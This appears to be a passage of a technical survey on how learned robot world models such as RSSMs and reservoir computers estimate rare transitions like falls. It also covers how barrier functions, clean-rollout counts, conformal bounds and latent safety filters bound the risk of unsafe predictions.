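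A robot's model could make the same mistake if a foot starts to slip while out of view. The latent state still represents the foot as planted when the next image shows a stumble. Training penalises the gap between the prior and the posterior, so the prior has to give some probability to a planted foot suddenly slipping. Unless the latent state also records how clearly the foot was visible, the model may then predict slips in rollouts that start from a clear view of a planted foot.

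Becker and Neumann measured the effect in a linear system whose true dynamics and noise variance were known. Its state consists of four numbers that oscillate and slowly decay, with a random disturbance of variance 0.01 at each step. They generated 1,000 sequences of 50 noisy observations and trained models to recover the dynamics and the variance, with everything else fixed at its true value. Training with smoothing recovered the correct variance, but training with the RSSM's objective gave a variance that was much too large and dynamics about ten times further from the truth than smoothing gave. The results hardly varied between ten random seeds, as one would expect from a bias in the objective.

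The test left out the RSSM's deterministic part $h$, so the size of the error may differ in a complete model. Even a moderate excess in variance would make rare jumps much too frequent. If the true $\bar V/\varepsilon$ was 10, a model with twice the correct variance would jump about 150 times as often as the real system.

Becker and Neumann argue that the extra noise also helps RSSMs. An agent that is still exploring keeps reaching states its model was not trained on, where overconfident predictions would mislead it. Many other model-based agents address this by representing epistemic uncertainty explicitly, but the RSSM works without doing so. As evidence, Becker and Neumann added smoothing to an RSSM through a second recurrent network that processes the images in reverse order, and found that agents scored worse. Adding Monte Carlo dropout, which represents uncertainty about a network's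 weights by randomly switching off neurons, did not restore the scores.

They then built the Variational Recurrent Kalman Network (VRKN), which uses exact formulas for smoothing and dropout for epistemic uncertainty. On the standard tasks, VRKN agents matched RSSM agents only when dropout was on. They also made four tasks harder by adding noise to the actions and by hiding parts of the image or supplying only one image every four to eight steps. VRKN agents scored higher than RSSM agents in all of these settings. The scores measure reward, so they are only indirect evidence about jump rates.

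Missing images probably make the model overstate the noise even more. Its belief drifts away from the real state while no image arrives, and an RSSM has to attribute the whole discrepancy to the last step before the new image. Smoothing can spread the discrepancy over all the steps since the previous image.

DreamerV3, released the following year, still infers each latent without using later images, and its uniform mixing adds more noise. Nobody seems to have repeated the variance test on it.

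### Learning jumps from a recording

The most direct evidence that networks can learn jump rates from observations comes from reservoir computing. A reservoir computer is a recurrent network with fixed, random internal connections. Training adjusts only a linear readout, so it requires a single regression instead of gradient descent.

In *Learning noise-induced transitions by multi-scaling reservoir computing*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024) tune a reservoir until its noise-free predictions settle into the right stable states. They treat the difference between each prediction and the next recorded value as noise. To generate a new trajectory, they run the reservoir forward and at every step add noise sampled from these differences.

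Their first test system is the toy model with a step size of 0.05 and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, but with different units of time. They trained on 10,000 steps and compared 100 generated series with 100 simulated ones. The number of jumps and the times between them matched closely. An ordinary recurrent network and SINDy, which fits an equation by choosing from a list of candidate terms, both failed at this task.

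Jumps were very common in this test. The ratio $\bar V/\varepsilon$ was 0.25/0.3, or about 0.83, compared with 10 in the examples above. The exact formula for the toy model gives a mean crossing time of about 230 steps, so each training series contained roughly 40 jumps. The series also contained plenty of data near the saddle, where the state was 43% as likely to be as at the bottom of a well. At a ratio of 10, only about one training series in 200 would contain a jump. The experiment therefore shows that a reservoir can reproduce jumps that occur many times in its training data, but leaves open whether it can predict their rate when the data contain none.

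A reservoir may settle at a slightly different speed from the real system, which makes the extracted noise too weak or too strong. Lin and colleagues multiplied the noise by 1.1 in this example to improve the match, which raises its variance by 21%. At a ratio of 0.83, this raises the exponential factor by only 16%. At a ratio of 10, the same correction would multiply the jump rate by 5.7. An engineer studying rare falls would also have few or no observed jumps to guide the correction.

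The researchers also tilted the landscape so that one well was deeper than the other, and they needed separate settings for the jumps in each direction. To predict how often a robot falls and how long it stays down, a world model has to get both directions right with one set of weights. Even in this experiment, the ratio was only about 1.8 for the deeper well and 0.17 for the shallower one.

In a 2023 preprint of the same work, the researchers tested how many jumps the method needs by shortening both the training and the test series. Halving them to 5,000 steps, which contain about 20 jumps, made no significant difference. The errors grew at 2,500 steps and were large at 1,250, which contain about five jumps.

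Lin and colleagues also applied the method to measurements of talin, a protein that folds and unfolds. The measured distance between the protein's ends jumps between about 15 and 30. A model trained on 7,500 time steps reproduced the waiting times in both directions, but training on 6,000 steps gave larger errors. They caution that a longer measurement might reveal further states behind high energy barriers. A model trained on the short recording has no data about those states, just as a robot's world model has no data about falls if none were recorded.

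*Multi-scaling reservoir computing learns noise-induced transitions with Lévy noise* (Lin, Kurths and Tang, 2025) extends the method to two harder cases: a system with two stable states and heavy-tailed noise, and a system with a cycle, which is closer to a walking gait. The generated waiting times again agreed closely with the test data. The training series contained a few dozen jumps, so this study also concerns frequent jumps.

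Training a model at one noise level and predicting at another might capture rare jumps. Akashi and colleagues did this with reservoir computers for noise-induced bifurcations. They proved that, with enough neurons and data, a reservoir without memory can recover the noise-free map from noisy recordings if the noise is independent from step to step and has zero mean. The reservoir learns a shifted map if the noise is biased, and it learns part of the noise as dynamics if successive noise values are correlated.

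In their tests on the logistic map, the network predicted most accurately when its training data contained a little noise rather than none. This is plausible because noise carries the system away from its attractor, so the data include what happens there. One could similarly record a system under strong noise, where it often crosses the saddle, and use those data to predict its jump rate under weak noise. Nobody seems to have tested this. It would require turning up the noise, which is easier in a simulator than on a real robot.

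Trained networks can also switch between attractors without noise. *Exploring the origins of switching dynamics in a multifunctional reservoir computer* (2024) studies a deterministic reservoir whose state lingers near a learned cycle that has become unstable, then escapes. Raising the spectral radius of the internal connections from 0.251 to 0.253 nearly doubled the escape time, apparently because the state made one more trip around the cycle before leaving. An RSSM could have a similar fault, and a rollout with the noise off would reveal it.

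### What a network can represent

*Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks* gives good evidence that a recurrent network with suitable weights can produce the right jumps, so a failure to learn them probably has another cause. However, its networks with several wells learned from the exact drift and noise of a chosen random process, not from recorded trajectories.

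Restricting the network's connections keeps the activity of all its neurons in a plane. In that plane, the network's drift has the same form as the output of a feed-forward network, which can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region with enough neurons. Training then only has to fit the strength of the noise and the drift at points throughout the plane, including near the saddles.

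An RSSM, by contrast, has to infer the drift and the noise together from image sequences, with few examples near the saddles. The embedded processes also have noise of the same strength everywhere, whereas an RSSM's $\sigma$ depends on its state. Even with the exact equations, a small average error in the drift does not guarantee the right jump rate, because the error near a saddle can be larger than the average.

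### Basins missing from the training data

A model can predict a jump into the fallen state only if it has a basin for that state. Researchers disagree about whether a model can infer a basin that is absent from its training data.

*Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) proves that data from one basin generally do not determine the others. A flexible enough class of models contains infinitely many that reproduce the training basin perfectly but are wrong elsewhere. Knowing the form of the equations can remove this ambiguity. For example, SINDy with the right list of terms can recover every basin from a single suitable trajectory.

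One study tested three common types of model on the Duffing system, a damped oscillator with two stable resting points. Each type was trained 50 times on four trajectories from one basin. The models reproduced that basin but not the other, and more data from the same basin did not help. When the training data came from both basins, the same types of model learned both.

In another experiment, the researchers took 20 recurrent networks that reproduced both basins and continued training them on data from only one. The error in the other basin rose about 20-fold, while the error in the training basin stayed about the same. This result is more worrying for an agent that keeps training its world model. As the agent gets better at walking, it supplies fewer new examples of falling, so its model might slowly stop reproducing the fallen state. Keeping old falls in the training data should help prevent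 this.

Göring and colleagues trace the failure partly to the initial weights. With the usual small weights, their recurrent networks start with a single fixed point. Larger weights produce more attractors but make the networks almost impossible to train. Gradient descent also has a harder time staying at solutions that capture both basins. These solutions are saddle points of the training loss, and removing the data from one basin adds directions in which training can drift away.

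A year later, in *Learning Beyond Experience*, Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025) got a very different result on the same oscillator. They trained reservoir computers with only 75 neurons on ten trajectories from one basin. The reservoirs predicted a second resting point in the correct place, and predicted which starting states would lead to it. Most mistakes were for starting states close to the basin boundary.

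The training trajectories had to start far enough from the resting points, which lie at about 3.16 and −3.16. When starting values were drawn from a range of at least about 7 in each direction, reservoirs trained on one basin did as well as those trained on both. With a range of 4, the reservoirs trained on one basin missed the second resting point, and trajectories that should have ended there went to a false attractor near 1.1 instead. Trajectories that start farther away show more of the system's dynamics as they approach a resting point. For a robot, recordings of stumbles and recoveries could provide similar information, while hours of steady walking would add little.

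Norton and colleagues also tried a pendulum that comes to rest above one of three magnets. Because the basins are closely interwoven, the team used a reservoir of 2,500 neurons and 100 training trajectories, all from the same basin. The reservoir predicted the correct magnet 67% of the time, compared with 47% for guessing the magnet nearest to the pendulum at the end of the observed motion. It predicted a small endless cycle instead of a resting point at one of the unseen magnets.

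These results are consistent with the theorem, because many models fit the training basin equally well and the training method determines which one training produces. Norton and colleagues suggest that the regression used for reservoirs favours simple solutions, which often happen to be accurate outside that basin too. RSSMs learn by gradient descent, like the recurrent networks that failed in Göring and colleagues' tests.

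The test systems may also have made the task easier. The oscillator's second basin is a rotated copy of the first, and the pendulum's three basins are rotated copies of one another. Lying on the ground is not a copy of walking, so a model has less information about the fallen basin if its training data include no falls. Neither study added noise to the trained models and counted jumps. If the fallen basin is missing, the predicted rate of falling into it is zero, whatever the noise. A false attractor lets the model jump to a state that the real robot could never settle in.

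### Comparing the model with a simulator

When the real system is a simulator that can restart from saved states, an engineer can use splitting on both the simulator and the model. The engineer can then compare how often rare falls occur in each without waiting for many of them. The simulator needs a source of randomness, such as uneven ground or disturbed actions. Both calculations should use the same policy and the same levels, with the levels based on something measurable in both systems, such as the height of the robot's body.

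Suppose one simulated run in 1,000 contains a stumble, and one stumble in 1,000 ends in a fall. In the learned model, stumbles are equally common, but one in 200 ends in a fall. The model predicts five times as many falls as it should, and the whole error arises after the stumble. The engineer should record more stumbles, retrain the model and repeat the comparison, because more data on ordinary walking would not fix the error.

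The engineer can use the same saved states to check the noise, by restarting the simulator many times from one stumble and measuring how widely the outcomes spread over the next few steps. When the model starts from the images recorded just before the stumble, its decoded predictions should spread about as widely. They can reasonably spread more if the images leave part of the state uncertain, so the simulator's restarts should vary the hidden details too. With a physical robot, the engineer can cause stumbles by pushing it, although a pushed robot may not fall in the same way as one that trips by itself.

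## From jump rates to bounds on unsafe predictions

An escape rate gives the chance of a jump per step. An engineer deciding whether to rely on a model usually needs the chance that something goes wrong at any point in a rollout. For an unsafe set $\mathcal U$ of latent states, such as those that decode to a robot on the ground, the horizon probability is

$$p_T(h_0) = P\big(h_t \in \mathcal U \text{ for some } t \le T \mid h_0\big).$$

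The probability of entering an unsafe region depends on the starting state $h_0$, so a single figure for many starting states has to be an average or a worst case. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, use the worst case over a set of starting states. They also point out that the horizon has to be finite because, with unbounded noise, the probability of entering any unsafe region over an unlimited time is 1.

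If the unsafe set is another basin's attractor and the rollout starts from a settled state, the escape rate is constant and

$$p_T \approx 1 - e^{-T/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the mean time to reach the unsafe set. In the toy model at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the Kramers formula puts $\tau$ at 6,600 steps, which gives 0.23% over 15 steps and 14% over 1,000. With the exact continuous-time mean of 7,300 steps, the figures are 0.21% and 13%. If the engineer counts the whole region left of 0 as unsafe, the probability over 15 steps nearly doubles, because half of the trajectories that reach the saddle fall back.

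The unsafe set can also lie on the slope of the basin the rollout starts in. Suppose $x < 0.5$ stands for a crouch so deep that the robot's body hits an obstacle. The state can get there without crossing a basin boundary, and it usually returns to 1 soon afterwards, so counting jumps between attractors would miss these visits. The potential at 0.5 is only about 0.14 higher than at 1, compared with 0.25 higher at the basin boundary. In continuous time at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a trajectory starting at 1 first drops below 0.5 after about 170 steps on average, roughly 40 times sooner than it reaches −1. (The toy model takes somewhat longer because it skips brief dips between steps.) A settled trajectory spends only about 2% of its time below 0.5, but over 1,000 steps it is almost certain to go there at least once.

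### Why the estimate is not a bound

The exit theorem describes the limit of weak noise and does not establish whether $\varepsilon = 1$ is weak enough for a particular RSSM. It also omits the prefactor, so a risk estimate based on the exponential factor alone can be too high or too low.

Every path the search finds has at least the minimum action, so any error it adds is in the unsafe direction, making escape look less likely than it is. If the search returns an action of 12 and another path has an action of 8, the exponential factor is about 55 times larger than the computed one. A safety argument needs a proof that no path has an action below some value, which gradient descent can't provide for a neural network.

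Even such a proof would give a weak bound on its own. A 15-step rollout with 30 Gaussian latents per step uses 450 random numbers. If every path to the unsafe set has an action of at least $S$, the rollout can reach that set only when the vector of random numbers has a squared length of at least $2S$. The probability of drawing such a vector is a rigorous upper bound on $p_T$. But the squared length is 450 on average, so an $S$ of 225 only shows that the risk is below about one half. A bound of one in a million requires an $S$ of about 304, whereas $e^{-S}$ reaches one in a million at an $S$ of about 13.8. Closing that gap would require knowing the shape of the unsafe set.

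### Stochastic barrier functions

A stochastic barrier function avoids both the limit and the path search. It assigns a number $B(x)$ to every state, low where rollouts start and high where they are unsafe. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, use these conditions:

- $B(x) \ge 0$ everywhere.
- $B(x) \le \eta$ on the set of starting states.
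- $B(x) \ge 1$ on the unsafe set.
- From any safe state, the expected value of $B$ after one step is at most $B(x) + \beta$.

(This $\eta$ is unrelated to the toy model's step size.) If all four conditions hold, the probability of an unsafe state within $N$ steps is at most $\eta + \beta N$.

To prove the bound, we stop each rollout as soon as it becomes unsafe. The average of $B$ over all rollouts starts at no more than $\eta$ and rises by at most $\beta$ per step, so after $N$ steps it is at most $\eta + \beta N$. If a fraction $p$ of the rollouts have become unsafe by then, $B$ is at least 1 on those and at least 0 on the others, so its average is at least $p$. Therefore $p$ is at most $\eta + \beta N$.

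The argument does not require weak noise, noise in every direction or an energy function, so it applies to an RSSM at $\varepsilon = 1$. The hard part is finding a suitable $B$ and proving that the last condition holds at every safe state.

Mazouz and colleagues restrict $B$ to polynomials, which they take to be of degree 4 in their experiments. They divide the safe set into small regions, and in each one they enclose the neural network between two linear functions. This turns the search for $B$ into a convex optimization problem that standard software can solve. Their networks predict the next state directly and have up to five hidden layers and up to 512 neurons per layer, with Gaussian noise of fixed covariance added to the output. The systems they model have between two and six dimensions:

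| System | Dimensions | Hidden layers | Regions | Certified probability of staying safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 | 480 | 0.995 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 5 | 1,920 | 0.492 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 1 | 3,840 | 0.599 |
| Wheeled robot | 5 | 1 | 1,728 | 0 |
| Double pendulum | 6 | 1 | 288 | 0.088 |

A certified probability of 0 means only that the method proved nothing, so the system may still be safe. Finer regions can raise the certified probability but take longer to compute. For the pole on a cart, going from 960 regions to 3,840 raised the certified probability from 0.375 to 0.599 and the computing time from 18 minutes to almost four hours.

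The certified probabilities also seem to refer to a single step. For the pole on a cart, $\beta$ is 0.385, so $1 - \beta$ is 0.615, close to the reported 0.599. With the same barrier function, the bound on the risk would exceed 100% after three steps.

When a system fell short of the 95% target, Mazouz and colleagues added a controller that steers the state towards the minimum of $B$. It acts only in regions where $B$ was expected to rise too much. With the linear enclosures, the controller cut $\beta$ to one in a million, and nearly all models reached the target. With $\beta$ that small, the bound hardly changes over hundreds of steps. An engineer could do something similar with a world model by changing the policy, but the bound would then apply only to the new policy.

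Mathiesen and colleagues replace the polynomial with a neural network trained to satisfy the barrier conditions. They verify the network with similar linear enclosures, splitting regions further where the enclosures are too loose. For a vehicle model, they certified an 87% probability of staying safe, whereas the polynomial method returned 0% or ran out of computing resources.

Neither method scales to models nearly as large as an RSSM. Mazouz and colleagues identify the division into regions as their bottleneck, and this step rules out a recurrent state with 200 dimensions. Both methods also assume that noise is added after the network computes the next state, but an RSSM's noise passes through the recurrent network.

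### A barrier function built from the quasi-potential

For the toy model, the quasi-potential supplies a barrier function directly. This worked example uses the continuous-time equation at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and treats reaching the saddle at 0 as unsafe. Let

$$B(x) = \exp\left(\frac{0.8\,\big(U(x)-U(0)\big)}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

At the saddle, $B$ is 1. At the starting state $x = 1$, it is $e^{-4}$, or about 0.018, which is $\eta$. The expected growth of $B$ per unit of time is

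$$\varepsilon B'' - U'B' = 0.8\,B\left(U'' - \frac{0.2\,(U')^2}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

For $x \ge 0$, this is largest near $x = 1.28$, where it equals about 0.093. The probability of reaching the saddle within time $T$ is therefore at most about

$$0.018 + 0.093\,T.$$

The Kramers estimate of the rate is 0.003 per unit of time, about 30 times smaller than 0.093. The bound is rigorous, but it exceeds 100% after about 105 steps.

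Much of the looseness comes from the position of the maximum. It is at $x = 1.28$, on the far side of the attractor from the saddle, where $B$ is high only because $U$ rises in both directions. Moving that way brings the state no closer to escape. The factor of 0.8 is needed for a related reason, because without it the expected growth would increase without limit as $x$ becomes large. Holding $B$ constant beyond $x = 1$ solves both problems and allows the factor to be 1, which improves the bound to about $0.007 + 0.0135\,T$.

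A much better barrier function exists. Let $m(x)$ be the mean time to reach the saddle from $x$, and $m_{\max}$ its largest value. As time passes, the expected remaining wait falls by exactly one unit per unit of time, so

$$B(x) = 1 - \frac{m(x)}{m_{\max}}$$

grows at the constant rate $1/m_{\max}$. In the toy model, $m(1)$ is about 362 and $m_{\max}$ about 363, which gives a bound of $0.003 + 0.0028\,T$.

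| Method | Risk within 15 steps | Risk within 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier with factor 0.8 | at most 16% | no useful bound |
| Barrier with factor 1, constant beyond $x = 1$ | at most 2.7% | no useful bound |
| Barrier from the mean escape time | at most 0.7% | at most 28% |
| Exponential estimate from the exact mean | about 0.4% | about 24% |

Barrier functions can thus give nearly exact bounds, but constructing the best one requires the mean escape time from every state, which is harder to find than the solution to the original problem. Splitting has a similar difficulty because its ideal progress measure is the unknown probability itself.

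The construction with a factor slightly below 1 also works in several dimensions, if the quasi-potential $V$ is smooth. For a drift $b = -\tfrac12 D\nabla V + R$ and $B = \exp\big(c\,(V - \bar V)/\varepsilon\big)$, the expected growth is

$$\frac{c\,B}{2}\left(\operatorname{tr}(D\,\nabla^2 V) - \frac{1-c}{\varepsilon}\,\nabla V^\top D\,\nabla V\right)$$

when $D$ is constant. The circulating part $R$ drops out because it runs along surfaces of constant $V$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the second term makes the growth negative everywhere except close to points where $V$ is flat. Near the attractor, $B$ is about $e^{-c\bar V/\varepsilon}$, so inside a region whose boundary lies on the slope, the bound shrinks with almost the same exponent as the true rate.

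An engineer could therefore use a computed quasi-potential to construct a candidate barrier function for a trained model. The quasi-potential would not need to be exact, because a proof that the candidate meets the four conditions is valid however the candidate was found. In discrete time, however, a step can jump over the boundary and land where $B$ is small, so the engineer would have to set $B$ to 1 throughout the unsafe set and average it over the model's actual one-step noise. Nobody seems to have done this for an RSSM.

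### Counting clean rollouts

For a trained RSSM, the easiest way to get a rigorous bound is to count the rollouts that reach an unsafe state. If 10,000 independent rollouts never reach one, the probability of reaching one within the horizon is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, because a true probability of 3 in 10,000 would give only a 5% chance of seeing none. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of latent dimensions, the type of noise or the shape of the basins.

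The bound improves only in proportion to the number of rollouts. Supporting a bound of one in a million takes about three million rollouts with no unsafe predictions, and one in a billion takes about three billion. At a million latent steps per second and 50 steps per rollout, these would take two and a half minutes and 42 hours, respectively. Sampling can therefore easily support a bound of one in a million if the model really is that safe, while barrier functions have not yet certified anything useful for a six-dimensional system without an added controller.

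A barrier function, though, bounds the risk from every state in the starting set, whereas counting estimates only the average risk over the starts that the engineer samples. If one start in 10,000 leads to a fall 1% of the time and the others never do, the average risk is one in a million. A planner may return to that start repeatedly because the model predicts a high reward there. To measure the risk from that start, the engineer would need a separate batch of runs, and would first have to know that the start matters.

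Repeated testing also weakens the guarantee. Suppose an engineer tests 20 versions of a model, each with a risk of 3 in 10,000 per rollout, and keeps any that produces 10,000 clean rollouts. At least one version will pass with 64% probability. Fresh rollouts of the chosen version would restore the guarantee.

### Conformal bounds from real prediction errors

Barrier functions and clean rollouts describe only the model. Conformal prediction uses recorded data to bound the difference between a prediction and what actually happens. Suppose an engineer has 99 recorded prediction errors. If the next error is exchangeable with them, meaning that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely, it has a 1% chance of being the largest. The largest recorded error is therefore a 99% upper bound on the next one, whatever the distribution of the errors.

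*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses such limits to control robots from camera images. Its world model has no random latents and predicts a latent state of 10 or 24 numbers in the tasks with safety constraints. A second network predicts the shape of the error around each prediction, and conformal prediction sets its size. The planner combines the errors of successive steps into a tube around the planned path and requires the whole tube to avoid states that a learned classifier labels unsafe.

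The method guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that the real latent state stays in the tube for all $T$ steps. Nath and colleagues derive this by allowing each step a failure probability of $\delta/T$ and adding these probabilities over the $T$ steps. This requires at least $T/\delta - 1$ recorded transitions, because with fewer the error limit becomes infinite. A 15-step plan needs 299 transitions for $\delta = 5\%$, but about 15 million for $\delta = 10^{-6}$. The method therefore can't give useful guarantees about rare falls without very large amounts of real data.

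The guarantee also requires the errors during control to be exchangeable with the recorded ones. A planner may break this assumption by choosing unusual routes where the model is wrong. Nath and colleagues reduce this risk by recording varied trajectories and keeping the tube inside the region that the data cover, but neither measure ensures that the assumption holds. The proof also assumes that the controller correctly handles every error within the limits, although the controller computes the tube from a linear approximation of the model.

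In tests with 35 starts and goals per task, the method met the safety constraint in every run for an arm with a forbidden range of joint angles and for a rope that had to avoid an obstacle, and in 94% of runs for an arm that had to keep a cube low. Planning with the same model and constraints but no tube was safe in 25% to 31% of the cube runs and 69% to 78% of the rope runs. This is good evidence that allowing for model error helps. But even 35 safe runs out of 35 only show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 8%.

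Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, instead predict the probability that a robot will remain safe. They use conformal calibration, aiming for about 90% of the cases with a 90% forecast to turn out safe. They tested the approach on a simulated racing car, a pole on a cart and small physical racing cars, and found it easier to predict calibrated probabilities than to say definitely whether a run would be safe. Over long horizons, pipelines that forecast future observations with a world model did better than those that predicted safety directly.

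Calibrated forecasts are a natural check on a jump rate because they can be compared with outcomes. But calibration describes groups of cases, so verifying a forecast of one failure in a million would take millions of recorded runs.

### Latent safety filters

A latent safety filter checks each action before a robot takes it and substitutes a safer one if necessary. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, train such a filter inside a world model. A classifier $\ell(z)$ assigns negative numbers to failures, and a value function $V$ (unrelated to the quasi-potential) measures whether the robot can still avoid them:

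$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}.$$

If $V$ is negative, the robot is expected to fail whatever it does. If the robot's proposed action would bring $V$ below a small threshold, the filter takes over.

Nakamura and colleagues used an RSSM for their simulated tasks. In a simple driving task, their filter avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states where this was possible, compared with 246 for a filter trained on the true state. In a block-lifting task, their filter reduced the share of runs with toppled blocks from 36% to 20%.

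Because the formula takes an expectation, rare jumps barely affect the filter's decisions. Suppose an action usually leads to a state with a value of 1 but has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a jump to a state with a value of −1. The expected value is 0.99998, so the filter allows the action. Nakamura and colleagues mention that the worst of several sampled transitions could replace the average, but 100 samples would include this jump only once in 1,000 decisions. The filter also does not bound the horizon probability. Even with a perfectly optimized value function, its assurance would hold only relative to the data used to train the model and the classifier.

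*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) adds a warning for situations unlike the model's training data. The method measures disagreement among an ensemble of networks and treats states where the disagreement exceeds a conformal threshold as failures. In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull out the middle block of a stack, 41% failed without a filter, 30% with the earlier filter and 20% with the new one.

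The conformal guarantee here limits false alarms but not missed dangers. With high probability, a new trajectory from the same distribution as the training data will exceed the threshold in only a small fraction of its steps. Seo and colleagues state that they provide no guarantee for the whole system. They also note that their safety equation ignores aleatoric uncertainty, so it shares the earlier filter's weakness with rare jumps.

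In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) show that ensemble disagreement can fail to reveal wrong predictions. They trained an RSSM on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast. There, the ensemble's predictions still agreed but were wrong, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next camera image. When recent errors are large, their filter checks a wider range of latent states around the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value among them. This filter intervened in time in the slippery zone.

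The range adjusts itself online, growing after an error falls outside it and shrinking otherwise. For trajectories exchangeable with the calibration data, the theorem bounds the fraction of steps on which the error exceeds the range. With the settings of their simulated robot arm and a run of $T$ steps, the following holds with 95% probability:

$$\text{fraction of steps outside the range} \le 0.2 + 0.1 + \frac{17}{T}.$$

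Over 100 steps, this permits errors outside the range on up to 47% of the steps, and over 15 steps it permits them on every step. Even one such error could compromise safety. Cao and Bansal say that the method reacts to errors and gives no formal safety guarantee.

Correcting predictions this way also requires a new image at every step. It can stop a robot from acting on a spurious jump, but it can't detect jumps in rollouts from the prior, which receive no new images.

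### From the model to the real robot

In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. A standard inequality gives the accuracy a model needs for its horizon probability to apply to the real system.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. Suppose that, from every safe state, the model's distribution for the next state is within a distance $\delta$ of the real one. Then

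$$\big|\,p_T^{\text{real}} - p_T^{\text{model}}\,\big| \le T\,\delta.$$

We can see why by imagining the model and the real system running side by side from the same state, with their random outcomes matched as closely as possible. They separate at each step with probability at most $\delta$, so the chance that they separate within $T$ steps is at most $T\delta$. As long as they stay together, either both become unsafe or neither does.

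If a model predicts a fall with a probability of one in a million over 15 steps and its error per step is one in 1,000, the real probability could be as high as 1.5%. Almost all of this bound comes from the model's error, so lowering the predicted probability to one in a billion would barely change it.

For a single Gaussian latent with the correct variance, an error of one in 1,000 corresponds to a mean that is wrong by only 0.0025 standard deviations. If all 30 latents have means that are wrong by 0.01 standard deviations, the distance is about 0.022, and over 15 steps the inequality allows the risk to differ by up to 33 percentage points. Most such errors would have little effect on falls, but the inequality must also hold in the worst case, in which every error pushes the robot towards the ground.

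The inequality gives no useful bound when the simulator is deterministic and the model receives its full state. The real next state is then a single point, to which a Gaussian model assigns probability zero, so the distance is 1 even if the model is excellent for any practical purpose.

The engineer can tighten the comparison by averaging the errors over the states that the real system visits, instead of taking the worst state. This helps if the model is accurate in ordinary walking and poor only in rare situations. The engineer can also compare coarser events, such as whether a stumble ends in a fall, so the model only has to get those probabilities right.

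In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) argues that any verification of a learned model depends on how well we know the model's error relative to the real environment. He writes that current estimates of this error are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution. An agent that keeps learning breaks this assumption, since a new policy can lead it to states where nobody has measured the error. He proposes updating the estimates as the agent collects data and using them to limit how far ahead it plans.

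A claim that the real risk is about one in a million over 15 steps requires the model's error per step to be below about 7 in 100 million. Without other knowledge of the system, ruling out an unmodelled event with that probability per step at 95% confidence takes about 45 million real steps, or three million runs of 15 steps. If none of those runs contained a fall, they would support the same claim without a world model.
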